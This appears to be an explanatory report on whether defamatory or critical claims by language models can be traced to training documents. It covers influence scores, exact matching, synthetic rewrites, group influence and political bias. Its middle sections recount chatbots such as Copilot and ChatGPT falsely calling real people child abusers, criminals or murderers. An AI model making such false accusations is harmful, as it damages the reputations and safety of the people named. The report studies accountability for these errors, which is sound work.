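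For language models, the main obstacle is the need for the training data. The need to know the type of network matters less, because almost all well-known language models are transformers. Zhang and colleagues assume that the outsider has all the training data, and say that lacking data undermines the task more severely than lacking access to the model. Without the data, an outsider can at best try to infer whether the developer trained on a particular document, which is a separate task called membership inference. The results are therefore more useful to an auditor who has been given the data by the developer than to Ellquist.

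Zhang and colleagues also found that an untrained network, whose parameters are still random, can produce somewhat informative scores. Using one could save money in some tasks, but it has learned nothing about Ellquist, so its scores can't show what a particular model learned about her.

A model's published parameters are not enough to trace its claims to training documents. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes tests on Llama 2, whose training data Meta has not released. The researchers instead searched SlimPajama, a public collection, and note that the passages they found are not confirmed training examples. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) lists pretraining data for every OLMo model it covers. For Llama 3, it lists only the public data that others used to train the model further.

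Kevin Roose would face the same difficulty with the Llama 3 rant. Anyone with the model's parameters could compute an influence score for his article about Sydney, using public web text to approximate the curvature. A high score would suggest that the article could have made the rant more likely if Meta had trained on it, but it wouldn't show that Meta had.

An outsider can get both the parameters and the training data of a fully open model such as Olmo 3, so the main problem is cost. At the speed Heo and colleagues measured for OLMo 2 7B, processing Olmo 3's roughly six trillion training tokens would take 333,000 GPU-hours, or about $1.7 million at $5 an hour. Keyword filtering would make the task affordable for a university group, and perhaps for a newspaper.

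Ellquist could therefore ask an open model the same question. If it also called her audits unreliable, someone could trace the claim in that model's training data and perhaps find the blog post. She could then ask the commercial developer whether the post was in its own training data, which the developer could check with only a text search.

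## What happens when the source has been reworded?

A model might generate the claim that Mara Ellquist "produces audits nobody can rely on", a phrase that appears in none of the six documents about her. The model may have reworded a document's content, or the user may have asked indirectly, without the words a search would need. Either makes the source document harder to find.

A training document may itself be a rewording of an earlier page. This has become common because developers now use models to rewrite web pages into training text. In that case, a tracing method can find the right document and still not lead to the person who made the accusation.

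### Renamed code

Rewording harms exact matching most. Researchers can test this with computer code, because renaming the parts of a program doesn't change what it does. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments from real programs and tested whether search tools could find each fragment's source among 100,000 programs. To imitate a model that adapts code to a user's project, they gave longer words that appeared at least three times in a fragment a 20% chance of being replaced by a random string.

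They compared OLMoTrace with their own tool, HybridSourceTracker. HybridSourceTracker uses embedding search to pick 100 candidates and then ranks them by "fingerprints". It makes these by cutting the code into overlapping runs of five characters, turning each run into a number and keeping some of the numbers. Renaming a word changes only the fingerprints around it, so two versions of a program still share many of them.

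The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right program always comes first.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 30 tokens | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 60 tokens | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 120 tokens | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 480 tokens | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Very short fragments rarely contain a renamed word, so exact matching can still use the whole fragment. In longer fragments, each renamed word breaks the match into short pieces that many programs share.

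The comparison is not quite even because HybridSourceTracker's scores seem to come from a test that renamed words in only half the fragments, while OLMoTrace's test renamed words in all of them. This probably explains little of the gap, since HybridSourceTracker's average score fell only from 0.73 to 0.69 when the researchers raised the chance of replacement from 10% to 60%. They don't report OLMoTrace's score on unchanged code, so the exact effect of renaming on its performance is unknown.

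Renaming is also a mild form of rewording. "Her reviews cannot be trusted" shares no words with "known for unreliable audits", so fingerprints would not connect them either. Gurioli and colleagues left out more heavily changed code because it might derive from one program or generalise over many, leaving no single right answer to score against.

### The FakeWiki benchmark

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested rewording in ordinary prose. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about invented people, places, organisations and ideas, and discarded any whose title seemed to name something real. For each article they generated five questions with answers of at most five words. They also made three kinds of variant:

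- A paraphrase gives the same facts in different words.
- A "retro-generated" document hides the five answers in an article about an unrelated subject, for example in a footnote or a picture caption.
- An "anti-document" keeps the topic, the name and most of the wording, but deletes or changes the facts that answer the questions.

An anti-document for Ellquist would be the critical blog post without its criticism of her audits. Embedding search would probably still rank it near the top.

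The researchers trained nine open models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants but not on the questions. They asked each question plainly and in four altered forms. To alter a question, they replaced many of its main words with unrelated ones, put it into a role-play, added irrelevant filler, or rewrote it indirectly, for instance as a riddle or a hypothetical scenario. An indirect question about Ellquist might be: "In a certain city, a woman checks the books. What do people whisper about her work?"

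Each tracing method ranked the documents using the model's answer and, in some versions, the question too. Recall@10 here is the percentage of questions for which the top ten documents included the original article, its paraphrase or the retro-generated document.

| Form of the question | Best search baseline | SteerFuse | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
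| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

The search column shows the best of eleven baselines, chosen separately for each model and form of question. SteerFuse combines an embedding search with the model's internal states, which are the numbers the model computes while processing a text. The trained ranker did best on average for every form of question, but it failed on more than four in five indirect questions.

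### How the ranker learns

The ranker represents the answer and each document numerically, using the model's internal states, ordinary text embeddings, or both. A small neural network converts each representation into a new vector, and the ranker scores a document by the cosine similarity between its vector and the answer's.

Li and colleagues trained the network on answers to plain questions about 80% of the articles and tested it on the rest. Each training example pairs an answer with a valid document and many wrong ones. Some of these are the documents for other questions, some are documents that an embedding search finds similar, and some are anti-documents. The loss is:

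loss = −ln( e^(score of valid document) / sum of e^(score) over the valid and wrong documents )

The score is the cosine divided by 0.05, which magnifies small differences. If the only wrong document is an anti-document, and both it and the valid document have a cosine of 0.6 with the answer, the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the anti-document's cosine to 0.5, the scores become 12 and 10, and the loss falls to 0.13. This is how the network learns to separate documents that contain the answer from documents that only cover the same topic.

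Training a ranker this way requires many answers whose sources are already known, and nobody has a list of these for the pretraining data of a commercial model. A developer could create one by planting invented articles, but a ranker trained on short encyclopedic facts might not work for a judgement about an auditor.

### Weighing the results

The ranker's lead over search may be smaller than the table shows. SteerFuse incorporates one of the eleven search baselines, and on plain questions the two score almost the same for five of the nine models. For the other four, SteerFuse scores about twice as high, for example 76.4 against 39.7 for Qwen3-8B. Yet Li and colleagues report that the internal states alone are a noisy signal, and that combining them with search adds only 2 points on average to the better of the two. Such a small gain is hard to reconcile with the doubled scores, so the search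 scores for those four models may be too low. If search did about as well as SteerFuse for them, the ranker's average lead on plain questions would be about 8 points instead of 21.5.

The baselines also don't include BM25. The only keyword method is MinHash, which estimates how much two whole texts overlap. The overlap is tiny even if every word of a five-word answer appears in a 500-word article, so MinHash found almost nothing. BM25 would probably have done much better on plain questions because they often contain an invented name.

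The tracing methods may not be the only reason for the low scores on indirect questions. The researchers don't report how often the models answered correctly. A model that misunderstood a riddle may have written something unrelated to the article, in which case there was no right document to find.

Indirect questions are also the easiest form of rewording for someone in Ellquist's position to handle. If the claim came up when a user asked which officials not to trust, she can ask the model about herself directly or search for her name and the claim together.

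The size of the corpus matters more. With one variant of each kind per article, the methods had about 14,000 documents to rank. OLMo 2's training data contains 3.2 billion documents, and far more of them would resemble any given answer.

More fundamentally, the benchmark can't show which version of an article the model learned the fact from. The models were trained on the original and its variants together, and a method succeeds if it finds any valid version. A method that always returned the paraphrase would score as well as one that always returned the original, even if the model had learned everything from the original. Anti-documents always count as wrong answers, but some may have contributed by making the model more familiar with the name, as the neutral biography does for Ellquist. One could test whether a method identifies the right version by training one model on only the originals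 and another on only the paraphrases, then checking whether the method's rankings change accordingly.

Li and colleagues did not test gradient methods, which they say address a separate, causal question. They describe a high-ranked document as evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". Their benchmark tests how well a method finds supporting sources that the model is known to have seen.

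### Training text written by models

Developers now produce text like FakeWiki's paraphrases in enormous quantities. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, explain that pretraining requires far more human text than is available. Developers therefore train models on existing pages that another model has rewritten. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data "a standard component" of training.

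The instructions to the rewriting model can be very simple. NVIDIA's documentation for its data software includes a prompt requesting "a diverse paraphrase of the same in high quality English language" in the style of Wikipedia. Niklaus and colleagues also had models turn web pages into lists of questions and answers, tables, tutorials and math word problems.

Some developers have published how much of this text they use. The original *Nemotron-CC* (2024) web dataset contained 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens out of 6.3 trillion. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, from August 2025, includes about 2.5 trillion tokens that models produced from web pages, 38% of the total. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model whose developers drew its training text from a collection of 20 trillion tokens. Their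 data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web text. If all the rewritten text went into the collection, it made up about a third.

*It's All Training* (2026) lists models from MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among the recent major releases that rely on rewriting. It also notes that many leading laboratories have built synthetic datasets and published none of them, so it is unclear how much rewritten text the best-known chatbots were trained on.

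A rewrite can have more effect on a model than the page it came from. According to *It's All Training*, earlier research found that models memorise web text better when it is reworded than when it is repeated. Yu and Xiong train their rewriting models with rewards that include data influence and faithfulness to the original, and keep adjusting them to target material the main model hasn't yet learned. If this works as intended, an influence method should often rank the rewrite above the original, and that ranking would be correct.

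Rewriting can also change what a page claims. FinePhrase, a dataset that Niklaus and colleagues made from educational web pages, contains 486 billion tokens written by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The dataset's description, Hugging Face's *finephrase*, warns that the text may contain hallucinations. The researchers found that using a model with more than about a billion parameters to do the rewriting generally brought no further benefit, which gives developers a reason to use small ones. But they measured benefit by how well models trained on the rewritten text did on tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning, which would hardly show whether a rewrite was fair to a little-known auditor.

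Even a faithful rewrite can make an accusation sound more authoritative. An encyclopedia-style rewrite might turn a blogger's "I wouldn't trust Ellquist's audits" into "Ellquist's audits have drawn criticism for their unreliability." A rewriting model may also add opinions that appear on no source page, which makes them harder to trace.

### Links between rewrites and originals

At least one developer keeps each rewrite with its original. Every row of FinePhrase contains both the source text and the model's rewrite, so someone who finds a suspicious rewrite can compare it with the original. NVIDIA's software can also keep both, because it saves the paraphrase in a separate field.

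Neither the description of NVIDIA's 2025 dataset nor the data section of the Trinity report mentions a field that connects a rewrite to its source page, though the developers may keep such records privately. Even if a dataset includes that link, a tracing tool will return only the rewritten text unless someone also copies the link into the index the tool searches.

Keeping links to sources is feasible even for very large collections. Gurioli and colleagues explain that each file in The Stack v2, the code collection they used, has permanent identifiers that lead to the project it came from, its history and hence its authors. Rewritten web text could similarly carry the original page's address, the collection date, and the name of the rewriting model.

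Some synthetic text has no single original to link to. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on the relations between documents, then uses it to write new documents for pretraining. SYNTH, the dataset in *It's All Training*, combines each source passage with a similar passage from elsewhere when generating an answer. An accurate record would have to list both passages, and it still wouldn't show which one led to a particular sentence.

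But SYNTH has an advantage for tracing. Almost all of it derives from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, so anyone could quickly check whether one of them mentions Ellquist. A model trained only on this data would also be less likely to say anything about her. The researchers' largest model declined to answer questions about 67% of the subjects that were not in the source articles, compared with 20% of those that were.

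### Where Ellquist's trail ends

Suppose the blog with the critical post blocks the developer's web crawler, so the crawler collects only the reworded copy, which doesn't credit the blog. A rewriting model turns the copy into a summary that includes "critics call her audits unreliable". The developer trains on the summary but not the copy.

A perfect influence method would now identify the summary as the contributing source. The summary has no author or web address, and nobody published it, so Ellquist would find nothing if she searched the web for its wording. The summary also refers to "critics", although the accusation started with one blogger.

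Neither the blog post nor the copy was in the training data, so both have a leave-one-out effect of zero. But without the post there would have been no copy and no summary, and the model might never have made the claim. Influence methods don't take into account how a training document came to exist.

If the developer kept the link between the summary and the copy, it could find the copy in seconds. To trace the copy back to the blog post, it would have to search outside its own data, for example by comparing publication dates and looking for shared details.

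If the developer did not keep the link, it could search for "Ellquist" in the pages it originally collected, if it still has them. Rewriting models usually keep names, and so few pages mention her that someone could read them all. The search would fail if the rewriting model had dropped her name, for instance by writing the copy as a word problem about "a city auditor" who makes mistakes in three of twelve reports.

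The developer might also have trained on several rewrites of the same copy, since datasets such as FinePhrase contain up to four for each page. Removing one rewrite would then probably change little, and gradient methods might find a smaller share of the rewrites, as they did in the CATT tests with many differently worded documents per fact.

Ellquist could find the blog post and the copy by searching the web for her name, and she could show that both support the claim and predate the model. But to connect either of them to the model, she would need the summary and a record of the page it came from, which only the developer could have.

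## What if the claim comes from many documents, or from none?

The accusation against Mara Ellquist began with a blog post, but apparently nobody had ever accused Martin Bernklau, a journalist in the German city of Tübingen, of what Microsoft's Copilot chatbot said he had done. In August 2024 he typed his name and city into Copilot to see how it handled the articles on his culture blog. According to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot described him as a 54-year-old defendant in a child abuse case who had confessed in court and was remorseful. Copilot also called him an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a con man who preyed on the bereaved, and it supplied his address and phone number.

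Bernklau had reported on trials for decades. "They were all court cases I wrote about," he told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick (2024) in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*. The documents that contributed to the false claim were therefore probably true, and he had written them himself, but they did not support the claim. As heise points out, the false conclusion would have remained even if Microsoft had listed his articles as sources, and the same thing could happen to lawyers and judges.

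### Was the answer search-based?

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, presumes in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that Bernklau's articles were in the training data and that the model learned to associate his name with words for crimes. But Copilot also searched the web. AlgorithmWatch's *Microsoft's Bing Chat* describes Copilot as a combination of GPT-4 and the Bing search engine, and Microsoft said that Copilot's answers were centred on high-ranking web pages.

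Details in the answers suggest that search played a large part. In a German television report transcribed by the video platform alugha, Bernklau reads out one answer that describes him as a 54-year-old from Tübingen and another that describes him as a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker from a different town. These details probably belong to two different defendants. A model could easily copy them from articles that a search added to its input, but it is less likely to have memorized them in training from a few local court reports.

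Other evidence is weaker. The claims disappeared after a data protection office contacted Microsoft, then came back about three days later. That is too soon for a large model to have been retrained, but either a change in the search results or a filter that stopped working would explain the return. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* describes a later test in which Copilot, asked about Bernklau, repeated a news report about the affair itself, so that answer clearly came from search. Yet its links led to videos of the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the national anthem, and only the fourth linked video was Bernklau's.

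The news coverage does not record which pages the original false answer cited. The most likely explanation is that Copilot fetched Bernklau's court reports and the model confused the author with the accused. Microsoft could have checked this in its logs. Instead, according to Nieman Lab, it gave Copilot a prepared answer saying that Bernklau was innocent. He later said that Copilot and ChatGPT had blocked his name completely.

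The same confusion can occur in a stored claim. Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick also describe Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT called a convicted criminal. He had in fact exposed criminal wrongdoing at a subsidiary of the country's central bank. He complained in early 2023, when ChatGPT normally answered without searching the web, so the model had probably learned the association in training. Many newspapers covered the scandal, and any of their articles could have put his name close to words about bribery and convictions, in which case no single article was responsible.

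### Ten documents that each suffice

Suppose ten documents criticise Ellquist's audits and any one of them is enough to teach the model the claim. Removing one changes nothing because nine remain, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Yet removing all ten would make the claim disappear.

Real models learn more gradually, but the problem is almost as bad. Suppose a model that has seen no critical documents completes "Mara Ellquist is known for" with "unreliable audits" 1% of the time, and each critical document closes half of the remaining gap to 6%. One document raises the probability to 3.5%, two raise it to 4.75%, and ten raise it to just under 6%. The table shows what happens when the developer removes some of the ten and retrains. The last column adds up the leave-one-out effects of the removed documents, as most influence methods do.

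| Documents removed | Probability of the claim | Actual rise in loss | Rise predicted by adding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.99% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 5.84% | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 3.50% | 0.54 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 1.00% | 1.79 | 0.008 |

The prediction for all ten is about 220 times too small. A developer who looked only at leave-one-out effects would conclude that none of these documents mattered.

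A document's effect also depends on which others are present. Removing the first of the ten raises the loss by 0.001, but removing the last, after the other nine are gone, raises it by 1.25.

### Group influence

The usual answer is to measure group influence, the combined effect of a set of documents on the model's output. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, notes that related training examples usually influence a prediction as a group, and that their total effect can be much larger than the sum of their individual effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes how the sum can also be too large. Two near-duplicates can each look highly influential, even though including both in training has roughly the same effect as including one.

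Both errors occur in the example, depending on the starting point. Removing one document from the full set has almost no effect, so multiplying that effect by ten gives far too small an estimate of the group's effect. Adding one document to a set with no criticism lowers the loss by 1.25, and multiplying that by ten gives 12.5, about seven times the group's true effect.

The Shapley value from game theory divides the credit more fairly by averaging each document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added. It gives each of the ten documents a tenth of the total, or 0.18. But calculating it exactly requires training 1,024 models, one for every possible subset of the ten.

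Even leave-one-out effects take a lot of computation to measure well. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model 2,550 times to measure them for just 50 short texts. In each of 50 rounds, they trained one model on all 1,024 texts in their set and 50 more that each left out one text, then averaged across rounds to reduce chance differences. Those 50 texts form 1,225 possible pairs and about ten billion possible groups of ten, so nobody can test every group.

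Someone therefore has to decide which group of documents to test. This is fairly easy for an unusual name, since a developer can take all the documents that mention Ellquist, or all those that criticise her. The developer could then measure the group's effect by retraining the model a few times without it. For a large commercial model, even one such retraining run is usually infeasible.

The alternative is to estimate the interactions between documents. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* does this with an estimator that predicted the results of retraining without whole groups of documents substantially better than earlier influence methods, on six combinations of dataset and model. It is less clear how well any such correction can handle ten interchangeable documents. In the example above, a developer could measure the effect of removing each document and each pair,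 and extrapolate from both to removing all ten. This would predict a rise in loss of 0.045, but the actual rise is 1.79.

Sometimes the decisive group is too large for anyone to read. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* looked for sentences that teach a model a grammatical rule without containing an example of it. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers set aside the sentences that showed the pattern directly, then removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. After retraining, accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the sentences chosen for one pattern lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, so the sentences were not just generally useful.

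This shows that influence scores can identify a group that matters even if each member matters very little. The result concerned grammar in a model with 67 million parameters, but what a model has learned about auditors in general may be spread over a similar number of sentences. A developer could learn something about the training data from a list of 60,000 sentences, but the list would hardly help Ellquist.

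### Removing facts from real training data

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) also removed groups of documents from the pretraining data of an existing open model. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose developers published checkpoints and the training data in its original order. They looked for facts that the model first got right at the end of a short stretch of training and continued to get right later. They then returned to the checkpoint at the start of that stretch, changed some of the documents, and repeated the training. This took 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, far fewer than in a full run.

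Each fact linked two names, such as France and Paris. In the first experiment, the researchers replaced every document that contained both names, 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell but was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. In the second, they replaced every document that contained either name, and accuracy fell to the baseline, so the model had apparently not learned the facts at all. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either experiment.

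They also tried the reverse, moving documents that contained both names from the next stretch of training into the current one. The model then learned many, but not all, of the facts early.

Documents containing both names therefore help a model learn a fact, but so do other documents. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from similar documents earlier in training, which the researchers left unchanged, or from chains of documents that connect the two names indirectly. The second experiment replaced between 17.3 and 43.7% of all documents, so it does not show which of them were necessary. Given these results, the single-name sentences that made up most of K-FAC's top results in the Wikipedia tests by Sindlinger and colleagues look less like mistakes.

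Nadkarni and colleagues ran another version with exam questions, which often don't contain a pair of names to search for. They used BM25 or an embedding search to find related documents and replaced the ones with the highest scores. On a set of science questions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% without the documents BM25 found and to 59.4% without those the embedding search found. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25%. BM25 had the larger effect on all three sets of questions and for both models. This somewhat supports OLMoTrace's assumption that shared wording suggests influence, at least for large groups of documents, but it is little evidence about any single document.

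Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, removed facts from a much longer stretch of training. They took a model trained on English and trained it further on 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, from which they had removed material about 500 facts. They tested the model in Persian by having it choose the right answer from five similar options. Because it might have learned a fact from its English training, the last column of the table covers only facts that it got wrong in English.

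| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Accuracy on all facts | Accuracy on facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Persian training | | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| Complete text | 0% | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.8% | 47.2% | 30.1% |
| Sentences naming both subject and object removed | 0.6% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% | 24.4% |

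Removing the sentences that named both the subject and the object lowered accuracy less than half as much as removing every sentence that named the subject. On the facts the model didn't know in English, removing the sentences that named both made no more difference than removing random sentences. The last column covers only about 240 facts, so differences of two or three points could be chance, but the overall pattern is clear.

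Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learned to connect the name with the criticism across sentence boundaries. In "Mara Ellquist is the city auditor. Her reports are unreliable", neither sentence contains both her name and the criticism. A developer who removed only sentences containing both would leave the criticism in the training data, and a tracing method that scored sentences separately might miss it.

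Removing every mention of a person is also hard, because text search misses nicknames, pronouns and descriptions such as "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels each passage of the English Wikipedia with the people, places and organisations it mentions, using hyperlinks, a program that matches names to known entities, and another that works out what words like "she" refer to. Searching by these labels found relevant passages better than text search did for 66 to 80% of entities, depending on the text search method. More than 97% of the results were correct, compared with as few as 27% for text search when many passages were retrieved.

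Labelling 3.6 billion tokens took five days on eight high-end GPUs. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 270,000 GPU-hours, roughly five times as many as computing influence scores for OLMo 2 7B. The method also relies on a database of known entities, so someone would first have to add Ellquist to it.

### Claims that no document states

Some claims have no supporting source. GovTech's *Did AI falsely accuse a man in Norway of a crime?* recounts how Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT who he was and got the false answer that he had killed two of his children. Unlike Bernklau, he had no obvious body of crime reporting linked to his name. The model may have produced the kind of text that often follows a question about an unfamiliar person with a Norwegian name, and people with little else written about them online often appear there because of a crime.

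Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied how such inventions arise. They trained small models on biographies of fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. No attribute could be worked out from another, so a model could only know a person's birthplace if it had seen it in training.

The models learned in three phases. They first learned how common each answer was overall, for instance how many people came from Shanghai. Their performance then stopped improving, and this plateau lasted longer when the data contained more people. During the plateau, the models developed the internal mechanism for looking up a person by name. They increasingly attended to the name when predicting an attribute, and when an experiment gave a new model this attention pattern from the start, the plateau disappeared.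 The models learned which attributes belonged to which person only in the third phase.

The researchers also tested the models on people who were not in the training data. At the end of the first phase, the models responded sensibly, spreading the probability over all the plausible answers in proportion to how common they were. But as soon as they began to learn facts about the people in the data, they also started giving confident wrong answers about everyone else.

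Suppose there are 100 equally common birthplaces. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of 4.6 on the correct one. If it puts 90% on one city picked roughly at random and spreads the rest evenly, its average loss is 6.8, which is worse than before it had learned anything about individual people. The models studied had about 44 million parameters and were trained only on biographies, so the size of the effect in a commercial model may be quite different.

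Large chatbots also get post-training that teaches them to decline some questions. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude, which also analysed how it adds 36 and 59, found that a question about a person activates a refusal by default, and that features for familiar names suppress it. When the researchers switched on these features for an unfamiliar name, the model produced false claims about the person. They suggest that this may happen without intervention when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has stored little else about the person. This could well be true of somebody like Ellquist, who appears in only six documents.

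The model then invents a claim based on what it has learned about similar people. Oji and colleagues found signs of this in the model that had seen no Persian sentence naming the subjects. Its accuracy was 32.4% when the wrong options were similar to the right one, but 42.4% when they were random. A Persian name makes an Iranian city more likely than a French one, but it doesn't help in choosing between two Iranian cities.

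Nadkarni and colleagues also showed that changing such patterns in the training data changes the model's guesses. They gave OLMo 2 sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and asked which person the pronoun referred to. The model did better when the answer matched the stereotype for the profession. The researchers then reversed the pronouns in documents that mentioned the professions in these sentences and repeated part of the training, which reduced the bias. The people in the test sentences are invented, so none of those documents was about them.

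### Can a method answer "no source"?

Strictly speaking, every claim has contributing sources, because the model learned all its behavior from its training data. For someone like Holmen, the useful answer would be that no document supports the claim and that no document about him made it noticeably more likely.

Influence methods rank whatever documents they have, so one always comes first, even if the claim came from none of them. TrackStar, for example, returned a full list even for the wrong answers where Chang and colleagues found no supporting passage. For an invented claim, such a list will tend to contain documents about people with similar names or jobs. BM25 also returns results as long as some document shares a word with the query.

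Exact matching can at least return no results. If a search of the complete training data for "Holmen" found no document about him, this would be strong evidence that no document accused him by name, unless it misspelled the name. But the search has to be for his name. OLMoTrace searches for every part of the answer, so it can return matches for stock phrases instead, as it did for Simon Willison.

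A developer could report "no source" whenever the highest influence score fell below a cut-off, but the cut-off is hard to choose. Normalised scores don't measure the size of a document's effect, and redundancy can make every document's effect tiny even when the claim has ten good sources. A low score could therefore mean either that the claim has no source or that it has many. The main benchmarks don't help much here, because they measure how high the true sources rank and don't penalise a method for listing documents when no source exists.

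The most direct test would be to retrain the model without any document that mentions the person. If the retrained model still made the claim, the claim would not depend on what anyone had written about her.

A check that takes less compute is to ask the model what a few hundred made-up city auditors are known for, using names of the same kind as Ellquist's. If it answered "unreliable audits" 5% of the time for them and 6% for her, nearly all of the claim would come from a general pattern about auditors. If the rate were 1% for them and still 6% for her, something specific to her name would be responsible.

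This check requires no training data, and for an open model it takes very little compute. But it can't distinguish an accusation against Ellquist from true articles in which she accuses somebody else. If Copilot's claims about Bernklau had been stored in the model, the check would have shown that they depended on his name, but someone would still have had to read the articles to learn that he wrote them.

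## Can the source of an opinion about a person be traced?

A tracing method can start from a fixed piece of text when the claim is a fact with one right answer, such as a birthplace, but an opinion has no single wording. A low opinion of Mara Ellquist could appear in a model's output as a claim that her audits are careless, a remark that her reports "raised questions", or a passage that praises two other auditors and mentions only her job title. Each wording has its own gradient, so each could produce a different ranking of the same documents.

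An opinion can also come from documents that never state it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained on people's reactions to situations took on the beliefs behind those reactions. In six models, answers moved 14 to 23 points towards the belief on types of test item not used in training. Removing the test items most similar to the training data barely changed this. A colleague's remark that he always rechecks Ellquist's figures might teach a model to distrust her in the same way, but a search for "unreliable" would not find it. Post-training can then soften or sharpen the opinion with examples that don't mention her.

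### Do models rate people differently?

There is good evidence that language models express opinions about people, at least about politicians. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) had 20 chatbots comment on 290 public figures, including US senators, Supreme Court justices and journalists. Each chatbot wrote 15 texts about each person in response to neutral prompts, such as a request for the most important facts about them. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the sentiment towards the person as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). The chatbots tended to write more positively about left-of-centre figures than right-of-centre ones.

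This gap could have causes other than a difference in judgement. An accurate summary of a politician's corruption trial would probably get a negative label too, and GPT-4o-mini may itself be biased.

In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) avoided the first problem by changing only the name. They put 1,319 politicians' names into the same 450 sentences, in six languages, and had seven models label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative about the politician. One sentence describes someone who "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". The label should not depend on the name, but it varied with the name for every combination of model and language. Left, centre-left and centrist politicians got more positive labels, right and far-right politicians got more negative ones, and the larger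 models showed stronger biases.

The variation shrank when the researchers used invented names matched to the politicians' gender, birth year and country. This suggests that the models were responding partly to what they had learned about the real politicians. But newspapers write about these politicians constantly, and a model has much less text to learn from about a city auditor. Neither study tried to find the documents responsible.

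### Comparing opinions in the data and in the model

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for an overall link between models' training data and their opinions. They sampled the data behind three open model families, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. About 95% of the pretraining documents had no clear leaning.

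The researchers then measured stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. They calculated a dataset's stance on each issue as:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

For example, 300 supporting and 100 opposing documents give a stance of 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the study used 239 statements from European voting-advice tools and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording and asking each version 30 times.

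The correlation between a model's eight stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The highest correlation was 0.96, for Olmo 3 after its first stage of post-training. The lowest was 0.66, for Pythia, and this correlation was not statistically significant.

A correlation like this can't identify a document, because it compares totals, and many different collections of documents could produce the same totals. It can hardly identify even the dataset, because the four pretraining datasets' stances correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model's stances correlate at 0.92 with those of its own dataset, and that dataset's stances correlate at 0.96 with another's, the model's stances must correlate with the other dataset's at 0.77 or higher. Ceron and colleagues also caution that the link is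 associative, so changing the data might not change the model's opinions in proportion.

Someone could run the same comparison for people by counting favourable and critical documents about hundreds of officials. This might show that models generally reflect press coverage, but it would be little help to Ellquist, who wants to know about six particular documents.

### How post-training changes opinions

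Ceron and colleagues found that political documents made up about 2.5% of the post-training data they examined, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining data, but were more lopsided. Rozado found a milder political leaning in base models, which have had only pretraining, than in chatbots. This fits the idea that post-training amplifies opinions, but he points out that base models' leanings are hard to measure because the models often write incoherently.

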